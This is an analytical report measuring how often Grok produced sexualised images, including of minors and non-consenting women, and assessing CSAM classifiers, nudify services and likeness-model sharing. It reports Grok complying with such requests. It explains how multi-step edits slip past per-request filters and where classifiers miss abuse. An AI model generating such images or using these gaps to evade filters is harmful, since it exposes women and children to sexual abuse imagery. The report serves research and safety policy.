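The sample is large enough that the 95% confidence interval for the total runs only from about 2.97 million to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images, which the group scaled up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

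Vergnolle describes this figure as "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, which overstates it. The figure is the middle of a range, not a minimum, and the group's definition of "sexualised" includes swimwear, so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of CSAM. The group also had to judge age from appearance.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended. If the same share applied to all 23,000 such images, nearly 7,000 were still accessible that day. Even when X removed a post, the image was still available at its own web address.

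Conger and colleagues studied a larger sample but asked a narrower question. They ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find pictures containing women and the other to judge whether a picture was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, or 1.8 million, were sexual images of women.

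The 41% figure is lower than the 65% partly because it leaves out men and children. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire in its sample were women. Applying that proportion to the 65% gives about 53% for women alone, which leaves roughly half of the gap. The newspaper called its estimate conservative, so a stricter standard for what counts as sexual probably explains much of the rest.

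AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analyses 20,000 images and 50,000 requests collected between 25 December and 1 January, and reports that 53% of the images contained people in minimal attire. Most of that week came before Musk's post, so sexualised images were already common when the volume rose sharply. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. That is four times the 0.5% implied by the other group's 101 images, but AI Forensics counted young people regardless of what they were wearing.

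By 13 and 14 January, the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%.

All three estimates come from classifying finished images, which cannot show whether the person depicted consented. The estimates would include an image of an invented woman in a swimsuit, or one that a user made from her own holiday photograph. They also do not measure the number of victims, since one person may appear in hundreds of images.

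### Fifty thousand conversations after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, studied both the requests and the pictures. They first asked X for data under the Digital Services Act's provision for researchers, but X declined. They then set up ten accounts to visit the public page of Grok's replies at random times and save the most recent conversations, about 20 per visit. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. They collected about 60,000 conversations a day from 19 February to 27 March 2026, starting more than a month after X announced its second restriction.

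| Stage | Conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Collected | 2,039,067 |
| Grok generated an image | 51,477 |
| Images still available for analysis | 50,041 |
| AI model found a request for synthetic NCII and compliance by Grok | 2,643 |
| A researcher confirmed both | 1,526 |
| User asked for an image of someone else | 1,469 |

The sample is close to random but probably over-represents conversations from quiet hours, because each visit returned about 20 conversations however busy Grok was. If abuse is more common at certain times of day, the estimate will be slightly off.

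The researchers used Qwen3.5, an openly released model that handles text and images, to check whether the user in each conversation had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person. They then used it to compare the pictures before and after to see whether Grok had complied. One researcher reviewed every conversation that met both conditions. This spared the others from seeing disturbing material, but left no one to catch that researcher's mistakes.

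The review rejected 1,117 of the 2,643 conversations the model had flagged, or 42%. These false positives were only about 2.3% of the harmless conversations, but because real cases were so rare, including the false positives would have raised the estimate from 3.05% to 5.3%. The same error rate would have added less than one percentage point to the January estimate of 65%, because most of those pictures did meet the definition.

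The published range of 2.94% to 3.05% reflects two ways of counting, not a margin of error. Only the higher figure includes 57 conversations in which users presented themselves as the person in the photograph. Fontana and colleagues point out that wording is an imperfect guide to consent, since a user may pose as the person pictured, and someone asking about a third person may have permission.

To check how many cases the model missed, three researchers labelled 200 conversations by hand, half of them flagged by the model and half not, and treated the majority label as correct. The model's recall was 98.5% for requests and 98.3% for compliance, so Fontana and colleagues infer that it missed few cases.

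That inference is too optimistic. The 100 unflagged conversations in the test represented more than 47,000 in the full set, so each miss among them corresponds to several hundred. A recall of 98.5% in a test of this size probably means that the model missed one request. If Grok complied with that request, the full set would contain about 470 more such cases, and the true prevalence would be about 4%. However, one miss in 100 is compatible with anything from a dozen to about 2,600 missed cases in the full set, and the upper end would put the prevalence above 8%. Checking a few thousand unflagged conversations would narrow this range considerably, but it would also expose people to more of the material.

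The sample excludes another 1,436 conversations because their images no longer loaded. Some users may have deleted their posts, and X may have removed others for breaking its rules, in which case the missing images would be worse than average. If all the missing images were synthetic NCII, an extreme and unlikely case, the prevalence would be 5.8%.

The judgements are also uncertain. The three researchers' agreement on the two questions scored about 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They disagreed about whether some pictures showed a real person, whether two pictures showed the same person, and whether an image was intimate.

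The 3% applies only to conversations in which Grok made an image. Synthetic NCII appeared in about one in 1,300 of all the conversations collected. The 50,000 conversations, like the public links that WIRED reviewed, leave out requests that Grok refused, so neither figure measures the share of harmful requests that safeguards missed.

### Who asked, and whom they targeted

The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 accounts, about 4% of those that asked Grok for images in the sample. Most of these accounts had only one case, but 170 had two or more and produced 56% of the total. The nine most active accounts produced 309 cases, or 20%. These figures understate repetition, because an account with one case in the sample may have had others outside it.

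Given this concentration, X could have prevented 687 of the cases (45%) by closing each account after its first confirmed case, provided the users did not return under new names. The users were presumably paying customers, given the January restriction, so opening a new account would have cost them money. The first case from each of the 839 accounts would still have occurred.

About 86% of the conversations had a single target. Women, or more exactly people whom the model classed as feminine-presenting, made up 80.9% of targets, and the check by human annotators found the model almost always right on this point. The researchers also sorted targets by public role:

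| Role | Share of targets |
| --- | --- |
| Content creators | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 23.9% |
| Private individuals | 22.7% |
| Other | 16.7% |
| Adult content creators | 6.2% |
| Politicians | 5.3% |

The 22.7% figure for private individuals matters because they rarely have an agent or lawyer looking for such images and may not learn that one exists. It is also among the study's weakest results. In a test of 200 targets, the model assigned the right role only 52% of the time, and even the human annotators often disagreed, since a face and a short profile seldom show whether someone is well known. Fontana and colleagues call the figure conservative because some private people were probably placed in other categories, but minor public figures could also have been classed as private. It is safer to conclude only that a substantial minority of targets were not famous. The most frequent named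 targets appeared in only 28 conversations each, so the abuse did not centre on a few stars.

The paper gives no count of children. It can't show whether the sexualised images of minors that appeared in January had stopped by February.

### Why the percentages do not form a trend

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | AI Forensics | Fontana and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
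| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January; 13 and 14 January | 19 February to 27 March |
| Sample | 20,000 images | 525,000 images | 20,000 images in the first period | 50,041 conversations |
| What counted | Sexual position, revealing clothing or suggestive fluid | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal attire | Explicit request for a sexualised image of a real person, with which Grok complied |
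| Denominator | All Grok images | All Grok images | All Grok images | Conversations in which Grok made an image |
| Classifier | AI tools and manual review | Two AI models, with some results checked by hand | Gemini for age | Qwen3.5, with one person checking every flagged case |
| Result | 65% | At least 41% | 53%, then below 10% | 2.94% to 3.05% |

Most of the apparent drop over time, from more than half of Grok's images to 3%, could come from the change in definition. The swimsuit picture of an invented woman counts in the first three columns but not in the fourth, and nobody has applied the fourth definition to the images from January. The synthetic NCII rate during the surge might have been 50% or 15%, which would imply very different declines since then.

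Only AI Forensics used the same kind of measure before and after X began to act. The fall it found, from 53% to below 10%, is good evidence that what Grok posted on X improved, especially as the total number of images was also falling. It is much weaker evidence of which restriction worked, because the later measurements were taken after the paywall and around the time X announced its technical block. X may have switched the block on before announcing it, or paying subscribers may have asked for different pictures. The improvement did not extend to Grok's own website and app, where AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity.

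Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether abuse was rising or falling, but their study shows that it continued. The 1,469 sampled cases involving someone other than the user amount to about 40 a day over 37 days, all after X had announced both restrictions. The researchers don't know what fraction of Grok's conversations they collected, so the total could be many times higher. On most days the share was in the low single digits, with several days above 4% and one slightly above 6%, whereas a brief lapse in the filters would have produced a single spike. Reporters who tested Grok in late January also got sexualised images, but the sample shows that ordinary users were still getting them two months later.

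### Harm that builds up over several edits

The requests in the confirmed cases help explain how abuse got through. Fontana and colleagues used a second AI system to sort summaries of the conversations by type of edit. The most common types were making clothes more revealing (60.4% of cases), changing to a sexualised outfit (54.1%), and removing clothing or otherwise exposing more of the body (42.2%). Others altered the person's pose, body or surroundings. The average case involved almost three types, so the shares add up to far more than 100%. A stricter threshold lowered the shares slightly but barely changed their order.

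Only 5.2% of cases involved replacing someone's clothes with swimwear, the example X gave when it announced its block. The block may well have worked for swimwear requests. Conger and colleagues noticed in January that Grok mostly ignored these requests but still put women into other close-fitting clothes. Without a breakdown from before the block, it is impossible to tell how many users switched to other kinds of edit, but a rule aimed at one garment clearly left many other ways to sexualise a person.

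More generally, a filter that judges requests one at a time can miss changes that build up over several edits. Suppose it scores how much each edit sexualises a picture, from 0 to 10, and blocks anything above 5. Three edits that score 3 each will all pass, although together they move the picture 9 points from the original, because the filter treats an already partly sexualised image as a neutral starting point. The text of a follow-up request may also seem harmless on its own, because its meaning depends on the previous picture or on another image the user attached.

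Checking the finished image does not fully solve this. If the image contains no nudity, an output filter may not distinguish it from an ordinary fashion photograph. The image is abusive because of how it differs from the photograph the woman posted, and a filter can't detect that difference without comparing the two.

The paper does not report how many rounds of editing preceded each image, so it is unclear how much of the abuse on X came from long series of edits. The sample averages about three posts per conversation, typically some earlier context, a request and Grok's reply. When one case includes several types of edit, they may all have come from a single detailed request. The data are therefore better evidence that users combined many small changes than that they made them one after another.

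Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation, including the earlier posts, attached images, request and result, before anything appears in public. In the example with scores, the filter would compare each new picture with the first photograph and stop the third edit, or even the second. The filter would have to recognise the photograph in other threads, and it would sometimes block people editing pictures of themselves. X could reduce the first problem by storing a link from every generated image to its source. The second is harder, because uploading a photograph does not show that the account belongs to the person pictured.

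## Tests of the classifiers that detect child abuse images

The groups that sampled Grok's output used classifiers to estimate totals, and a person could correct some of the errors afterwards. Platforms use classifiers to find individual files among their users' uploads. A false alarm can expose someone's private photographs to a stranger, and a missed abuse image may stay online until somebody reports it. Suppliers did not publish their error rates until November 2026, when OpenAI released detailed results for a classifier of its own.

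### From an upload to a report

Platforms usually start with hash matching. Software reduces a picture to its coarse pattern of light and dark, encodes the pattern as a string of bits called a perceptual hash, and compares it with a list of hashes from confirmed abuse images. Two hashes can match even if a few bits differ, so the software can catch edited copies. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for software developers, points out that a platform needs both the matching software and a list, and that some suppliers offer only one. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ are matching software. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives companies' reports of CSAM, supplies lists.

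A picture that matches no known abuse image goes to a classifier, which estimates from the content how likely it is to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *CSAM Detection* describes a classifier that the moderation company Hive offers with Thorn. The software converts the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and deletes the original. It then calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each class. In an example from Hive's *CSAM Detection API Reference*, an abuse image scores 0.98 for CSAM, 0.01 for pornography and 0.01 for "other".

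The platform sends pictures that score above a set threshold to a trained reviewer. If the reviewer confirms the abuse, the platform reports it to NCMEC or a local hotline, with details such as IP addresses and device identifiers that can help police find the suspect. The picture's hash can then be added to a list so that later copies match immediately.

Chatbots also need to check uploads for abuse images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users upload such images to ChatGPT and ask for detailed descriptions. At the time, OpenAI checked uploads with hash matching and Thorn's classifier, and its staff looked only at what a classifier had flagged.

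Generated images weaken the hash-matching step because each one is new. One review of an old photograph is enough to block every copy, but newly generated pictures are not on any list, so each needs its own score and possibly its own review. NCMEC offers a list of hashes for AI CSAM, which helps against pictures that keep circulating but not when they first appear. According to Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026), this material is still a small share of all CSAM. As that share grows, more depends on the classifier and the people who check its flags.

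### One abuse image in 100,000

Suppose users upload 10 million images to a platform, and 100 of them (1 in 100,000) are CSAM. A classifier with 90% recall catches 90 of the 100. Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless images, which is about 10,000.

Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags = 90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

The classifier correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless images, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct. For half its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless image in 111,000.

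The same classifier would have a precision of 99.9% on a collection in which half the images were CSAM. A supplier could therefore publish a very high precision that is almost useless to a customer estimating its reviewers' workload. Recall and the false-alarm rate are more useful to publish, because a platform can combine them with its own estimate of prevalence. Even those rates can change if the platform's images differ from the test images.

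Hive's chief executive, Kevin Guo, wouldn't share accuracy figures with Ars Technica, but he said no platform would want a product if 99 of every 100 flags were wrong (*Child safety org launches AI model*, 2024). The classifier in the example is that kind of product, yet it would look very accurate in most laboratory tests.

Platforms can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but they then miss more abuse. The rates in this table are invented, and the review times assume 30 seconds per image:

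| Threshold | Abuse images caught | Abuse images missed | Harmless images flagged | Precision | Review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 70 | 30 | 500 | 12.3% | 5 hours |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| Low | 97 | 3 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 834 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds 20 more abuse images but requires about 480 extra reviews for each. Lowering it from medium to low finds only seven more and requires nearly 13,000 extra reviews for each. A large company could pay for that, but a small one without a safety team would probably choose the high threshold and miss 30 out of 100 abuse images. Platforms with the same classifier can therefore leave very different amounts of abuse online.

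### OpenAI's model card

OpenAI released its classifier on 16 November 2026 with a model card, a document that describes how a model works and how well it performed in tests. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first for a CSAM classifier. ROOST makes Coop, a free program for reviewing flagged content, and worked with OpenAI to connect it to the classifier. Organisations approved by OpenAI can use the classifier for free, but they must be able to review what it flags and report abuse to NCMEC.

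A company may not simply collect abuse images to train a model. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on data from past cases, under restricted access. Because the data is real abuse material, OpenAI didn't need the kind of harmless stand-in used to test image generators. But past cases contain only abuse that somebody found. If earlier tools and investigators tended to overlook certain kinds of images, the test set will contain too few of them, and measured recall will probably be too high.

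The card separates offline evaluation on a fixed set of labelled images from online evaluation on real traffic. Offline tests can measure recall because the tester knows which images are abusive. Measuring recall on real traffic is far harder because someone would have to find the abuse that the classifier didn't flag. In the example with 10 million uploads, the medium threshold leaves ten abuse images among nearly 10 million unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to look at about a million images to find one miss.

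OpenAI's online evaluation compared its new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. By the company's estimate, switching to the new classifier would cut the number of flagged images by 48% and barely change how many abuse images were found, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Flagged images were also about twice as likely to show abuse, but this follows from the first result, because if the number of correct flags stays the same and the total falls to 52%, precision rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9.

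The comparison doesn't show either tool's actual precision. It could have risen from 1% to 2%, or from 40% to 80%. But even if every flag from the new classifier was correct, only about 52% of the old tool's flags could have been, so about 48% or more of the images that the old tool sent to reviewers were false alarms.

The two tools found the same number of abuse images, but this doesn't show that either finds most of them. Both might catch 95%, or only 50%. OpenAI's tool clearly saves reviewers time, which a platform could use to lower its threshold and catch more abuse. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) adds that the images came from ChatGPT and that other services may see different results. People upload different things to a chatbot than to a dating site or a file store.

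Three companies tried the classifier before its release. Their results measure different things:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI, which makes a video generator | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to a penalty |
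| SafetyKit, which sells moderation software | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one type of image |

The 72% from fal is far higher than the 0.9% in the example. If 1 in 100,000 of its images were CSAM and recall were 90%, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless image in 280,000 to reach that figure. A high threshold may bring the error rate close to that. The other likely explanation is that abuse is much more common among the images fal checked, which could well be true of a service that hosts generators. The rate from invideo AI is harder to interpret, because a company may have reasons not to ban someone whose flagged image was abusive, and may ban someone whose image fell short of CSAM.

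ROOST reports that the classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. This is a large gap now that generators produce realistic clips. A platform could run the classifier on single frames, but checking many frames per clip would increase the chance of a false alarm.

### Who stays unprotected

The card also breaks down recall by age, sex and race. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main CSAM signal flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test.

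The gap looks larger in miss rates than in detection rates. The classifier missed 38.7% of the abuse images tagged as Black and between 9.7% and 15.5% of the others, so it was two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image of a Black child. Chance is unlikely to explain this unless very few images were tagged as Black. Even with 100 such images, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 51% to 71%.

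An overall average would have hidden this. If one test image in ten had the tag and recall for the rest averaged 88%, overall recall would be 85%, close to the results for the other groups.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test set is representative. They want OpenAI to investigate the causes. The training data may have contained too few images of Black children. The classifier may also overestimate Black children's ages and score the images as adult pornography, or the images tagged as showing Black children may have been harder to judge for some other reason, such as poor lighting. More training data would help if there were too few images, but fixing the age estimates might require better age labels. The tags are also crude, since US racial categories don't measure skin tone or any other aspect of appearance.

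Lowering the threshold would catch more of the missed images but would also cause more false alarms for everyone. Lowering it only for Black children would require software to estimate the race of every child in every upload, and that software would also make errors.

A missed image can also cause further misses. If no reviewer sees it, nobody adds its hash to a list, so copies also pass the hash checks on other platforms. The image is also missing from the case files that developers use to train the next classifier. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but it could keep the gap open even if no one intends it.

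Platforms can't solve the problem by switching to another product. Rodriguez and colleagues note that no other developer publishes a model card, so customers can't tell whether a rival does better or worse. They expect similar biases in rival products, given the record of other moderation software. Since platforms rely on very few classifiers, a weakness in one may affect a large part of the internet.

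They judge the card favourably overall and argue that publishing such gaps is the first step towards closing them. One of the five, Camille François, works at ROOST, which had an interest in the launch. But they praise the disclosure, and they don't play down the result for Black children.

### What other suppliers disclose

Thorn and Google offer the best-known alternatives. Thorn advertises its classifier for checking training data, users' inputs and a generator's outputs. Google's Content Safety API gives each file a priority for review, which is higher if the file is more likely to contain CSAM. These descriptions don't include how often the products fail.

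According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, a safety engineer choosing a detection product usually can't find out how much AI-generated child sexual abuse material it misses, how its results vary with gender and skin tone, or whether it works as well on video as on still images. Without this information, platforms set their thresholds for flagging content badly and hire too many or too few reviewers.

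Suppliers have some reasons not to publish test results. A company that discloses its failures may attract criticism or lawsuits while its competitors disclose nothing, and ROOST calls the resulting reluctance to go first a "tragedy of first movers". Offenders might also learn which images are likely to get through, though a recall rate for a broad group gives them little practical help. Coop now shows a model card for every product that connects to it and leaves fields empty where the supplier has provided no information.

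Separate cards still wouldn't allow a fair comparison, because each supplier would use its own test images and its own definition of abuse. OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks in its card. Rebecca Portnoff, who was Thorn's vice president of data science in 2024, leads research that ROOST has begun into the accuracy of these tools. She knows the field from working in it, but a benchmark that covers Thorn's product would be more convincing if people with no ties to a supplier checked the results.

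### Generated or real, child or adult

OpenAI's classifier separately flags abuse images that may be AI-generated, which the company describes as a first for a widely available product. The flag can help reviewers look at new photographs before generated images.

Such a ranking risks delaying the review of real photographs. Suppose a platform finds 1,000 new abuse images, of which 100 are generated. A detector recognises 90 of the generated images but also wrongly labels 5% of the 900 photographs, or 45, as generated. If reviewers left all 135 labelled images until last, a third of the images left waiting would be real photographs. These rates are invented, but Leng and colleagues found that real detectors can do worse on everyday scenes from newer generators.

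Thorn points out that an AI-generated image may depict a real victim of continuing abuse, so correctly labelling an image as generated doesn't establish whether a child needs help. Investigators can't set an image aside just because it is AI-generated, and still have to find out whether it depicts a real child.

Judging age is just as uncertain near the legal limit. People look much the same just before and just after they turn 18, so a classifier that separates CSAM from pornography will make many of its mistakes with older teenagers and young adults. Even the best filter that Creţu and colleagues tested made many mistakes when looking for children in ordinary pictures. Some products detect abuse only through indirect signals, including an estimate of age. If a product flagged an image only when a nudity check and an age check both caught it, and each check caught 90% of abuse images with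 unrelated failures, the product would catch only 81% of them.

Investigators can sometimes identify the child in a photograph and look up a date of birth. An invented person in a generated image has no date of birth, so a test has to treat the age that human raters think they see as the true age. A classifier's accuracy on these images therefore can't be established more reliably than the raters agree on the ages.

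### Why no classifier can detect an adult's consent

A better classifier could make fewer errors about age, but an image alone may not show whether the person in it consented to its publication. Suppose a woman sends her partner a nude photograph, and he posts it on a public site after they separate. The file he posts can be identical to the one she sent willingly. An image classifier gives identical files the same score, so it must be wrong about one of them, however much data its developer collects.

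Synthetic images have the same problem. Face recognition could perhaps identify the woman in one, but it would require searching everyone's faces and couldn't show whether she had agreed.

A confirmed image of child abuse is abusive whoever posts it, so every copy gets the same label and past cases can serve as training data. The label for an intimate picture of an adult depends on who shared it, with whom and when, and it changes if she withdraws her permission. Once she reports a picture, the platform knows she does not consent and can use a hash list to block copies. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used hash matching for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) but was still looking for adequate technology to detect new CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery. OpenAI's classifier may help with new CSAM.

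A classifier that detects child abuse images would do little for a woman whose classmate turned her holiday photograph into a nude, because the correct class for that picture under a scheme like Hive's is "pornography". If she were 17, the correct class would be "CSAM", and detection would depend on whether the software classified her as a minor based on her appearance.

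## Surveys of tools that have no safeguards

Nudify services and altered models that people run at home do not have the filters that OpenAI measures and reporters try to get past. Their makers want to allow sexual images, so there is no miss rate to measure. Researchers instead count the tools, record what each one offers and charges, and trace the ordinary companies it relies on for hosting, customers and payment.

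*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to identify 11 categories of technology behind synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery, and groups them by five roles. Datasets, models and the apps that run them are used to create the images. Social platforms and dedicated sites distribute them. Communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores help people find the tools. Model-sharing sites and web hosts supply infrastructure, and payment processors collect the money. Most of these categories include firms that could act even when a tool's maker won't.

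Those firms matter because the usual technical safeguards don't fit tools made for abuse. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) compares the measures in NIST's report on synthetic content with nearly 200 nudify programs and finds three gaps. Labels do little to prevent harm, since some of these programs already mark their output as fake and the people depicted still suffer. Matching against confirmed abuse images works better for children than for adults, because a picture doesn't show whether an adult consented. Most importantly, word filters and red-teaming depend on users typing requests and operators wanting to refuse some of them, but a nudify program may need only a photograph, and its operator doesn't want to refuse any request.

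### Altered models of real people

People who want images of one particular person can adapt an open-weight model to draw her. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on:

New weights = original weights + B × A

B and A are thin grids of numbers. If the original weights form a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, an add-on made from a 1,000 by 8 grid and an 8 by 1,000 grid has 16,000 numbers to train instead of a million. The file is small, quick to make and easy to copy. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) warns that such files also run offline, which makes them very hard to remove once people have shared them.

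In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models on a large sharing site in December 2024 that uploaders had tagged as depicting a celebrity. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Uploaders used the tag loosely, and one person tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Some uploaders said they had needed only about 20 photographs to make a model. The researchers also labelled by hand more than 15,000 models from two model families on two sites. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, 96% of whom were women.

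None of these figures is a count of sexual images. One download may lead to thousands of pictures or none, and some fans presumably want an ordinary portrait. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and 0.2% had "nude". But the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a model was for. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images for ethical reasons, so they could not check.

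The uploads came from 2,804 accounts. Half had uploaded only one model each, and the other half uploaded 96% of the total. One account had uploaded 975 models. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the most active uploaders, which would slow the supply of new models but would not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

### When a sharing site changed its rules

Model-sharing sites can remove these files, but their early rules left gaps. The site with 34,439 celebrity models restricted the sample pictures that uploaders displayed, but not what a model could generate. A second, more general site prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it. In their closer study, Hawkins and colleagues found 197 models of real people on the second site and 1,884 on the first. The stricter rule may explain part of that difference, but the sites attract different users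 and the researchers selected models from each in different ways.

In April 2025 the first site banned all models based on real people. Users then copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to the second site, according to reporting by 404 Media that Ding and colleagues cite. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted four months earlier. The second site's rules already prohibited these models. Nobody knows how many others survive on private computers. Newcomers probably have more trouble finding a ready-made model than before the ban, but no study has measured whether people now make fewer images. Ding and colleagues say such knock-on effects still need research.

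Screening uploads seems to have worked better for models that produce CSAM, at least on the site doing the screening. Hawkins and colleagues report that the first site had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and was removing roughly five to ten models a month. They found no models there for making photorealistic images of minors. But in December 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 models on a single dark-web forum, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims. Screening kept such models from casual users of a mainstream site, but committed offenders could still get them elsewhere.

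People can also pay someone to do the work. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identifies 593 offers of AI-generated sexual content on a well-known freelance marketplace, including offers to train custom explicit models. About 88% of the offers broke the marketplace's own rules. Three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025, the year of the sharing site's ban, though there is no evidence that the ban led them to join. Over half the sellers aimed their work at an adult subscription site, so some of their customers may want an invented performer rather than a picture of someone they know.

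### What nudify services sell

In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) went through 20 nudify websites screen by screen, as a customer would. Nineteen were aimed at making images of women, and the average price was $0.31 an image. Five resold access to their software, which lets other people open a nudify site without building the technology.

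*New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps* (Bernard, 2025) summarises a study of 29 nudify apps by Kaylee Williams, a researcher at Columbia University. All 29 could undress women, but only 12 could undress men. Apps that could not undress men would give a man in a photograph a female body. Twenty-six apps had a free trial or free tier, and almost half offered a way to have images taken down.

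Williams had started with 101 candidates and, for legal and ethical reasons, left out any that didn't require users or the people pictured to be adults. The 29 are therefore probably more cautious than the market as a whole. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's broader survey, *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), supports this. It covers 181 websites, of which 163 were accessible from Britain. Two of those verified that users were over 18, 61 asked them to click a button saying so, and 100 had no age check.

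The institute, a research charity, estimates that the 181 sites had 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The number of people was probably lower, because someone who visits three sites is counted three times. The survey also included face-swap, photo-editing and clothes-changing sites if they could produce sexual images, and many of their visitors may have had innocent purposes. The traffic figures come from a commercial model, not the sites' own records, and there was no data for 21 sites.

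The market may well have grown since 2023, as the institute concludes, but comparing its figures with Graphika's doesn't establish this. In 2023 Graphika, an analysis company, counted 24 million monthly visitors to 34 providers, an average of about 700,000 each. The institute's sites averaged about 250,000, which suggests that the later survey included smaller sites. Totals also depend heavily on which tools are counted. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* put combined traffic to ten leading nudify sites at just over 10 million visits in October 2025. The institute's top ten averaged about 54 million a month that winter, probably because it included more general tools.

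Following one service over time gives better evidence of persistent demand. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reports that a nudify site often named in the press had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

### How customers find them

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also estimated how people reached its ten most visited sites, which drew 161 million visits in three months:

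| How visitors arrived | Share of visits | Who could act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 52.5% | Web hosts and domain registrars |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% | Search engines |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% | Owners of those websites |
| Social media | 3.6% | Social platforms |
| Display advertising | 2.7% | Advertising platforms |

More than half the visits would continue even if every search engine and social platform removed its links tomorrow. Removing the links could have a larger effect over time than the table shows, though, because many people who now go straight to a site must have found it somewhere first.

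Search engines send these tools more traffic than any other service that could cut it off, and there is little sign that they have done so. For its 2025 audit, *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tried three common search terms on Google, Bing and Yahoo, and every search led to a tool within the first 20 results. That year, 47 state attorneys general asked the three companies to steer users away from such tools. In the institute's 2026 survey, a simple search still produced links on the first page of all three, often through articles ranking the "best" services, including one on a crochet website.

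The same survey asked six chatbots for a list of nudify apps, and all six refused. They included Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, so both companies have software that declines this request while their search engines answer it. The search engines could rank the tools lower and still serve the journalists, parents and victims who search for the same words.

Advertising brings in fewer visitors, but it reaches people who weren't looking for a nudify service. The institute found one advertisement that ran more than 600 times on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. Meta prohibits such advertising and removed some copies, but others appear to have stayed up for months. On X, 3,674 accounts posted links to one tool more than 7,000 times in about five months, often beneath photographs of women and in one case beneath pictures of a visibly underage girl. In its 2025 audit, the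 institute also found advertisements that used the names of defunct tools to catch people searching for them.

Customers do some of the promotion in return for credits from the services. About two thirds of the apps in Williams's study rewarded users for recruiting others. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) tracked mentions of nudify apps on a large discussion site and found that one app dominated until October 2025. The operator then changed the app's terms so that it could end rewards and cancel users' credits. Promotion dwindled, and most later mentions came from users complaining about lost credits.

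The researchers take this as evidence that a provider's actions can reduce promotion. The provider here was the nudify company itself, and its motives are unknown, so the episode doesn't show that a platform could get the same result by deleting posts. It does suggest that many promoters stop when they are no longer rewarded, which gives some leverage to the payment firms and to the ordinary software companies whose products track referrals for these sites.

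### Removal from app stores

The clearest record of what follows a clampdown comes from Apple's and Google's app stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. Ding and colleagues report that the apps had 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million. Each company then removed more than two dozen of them, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

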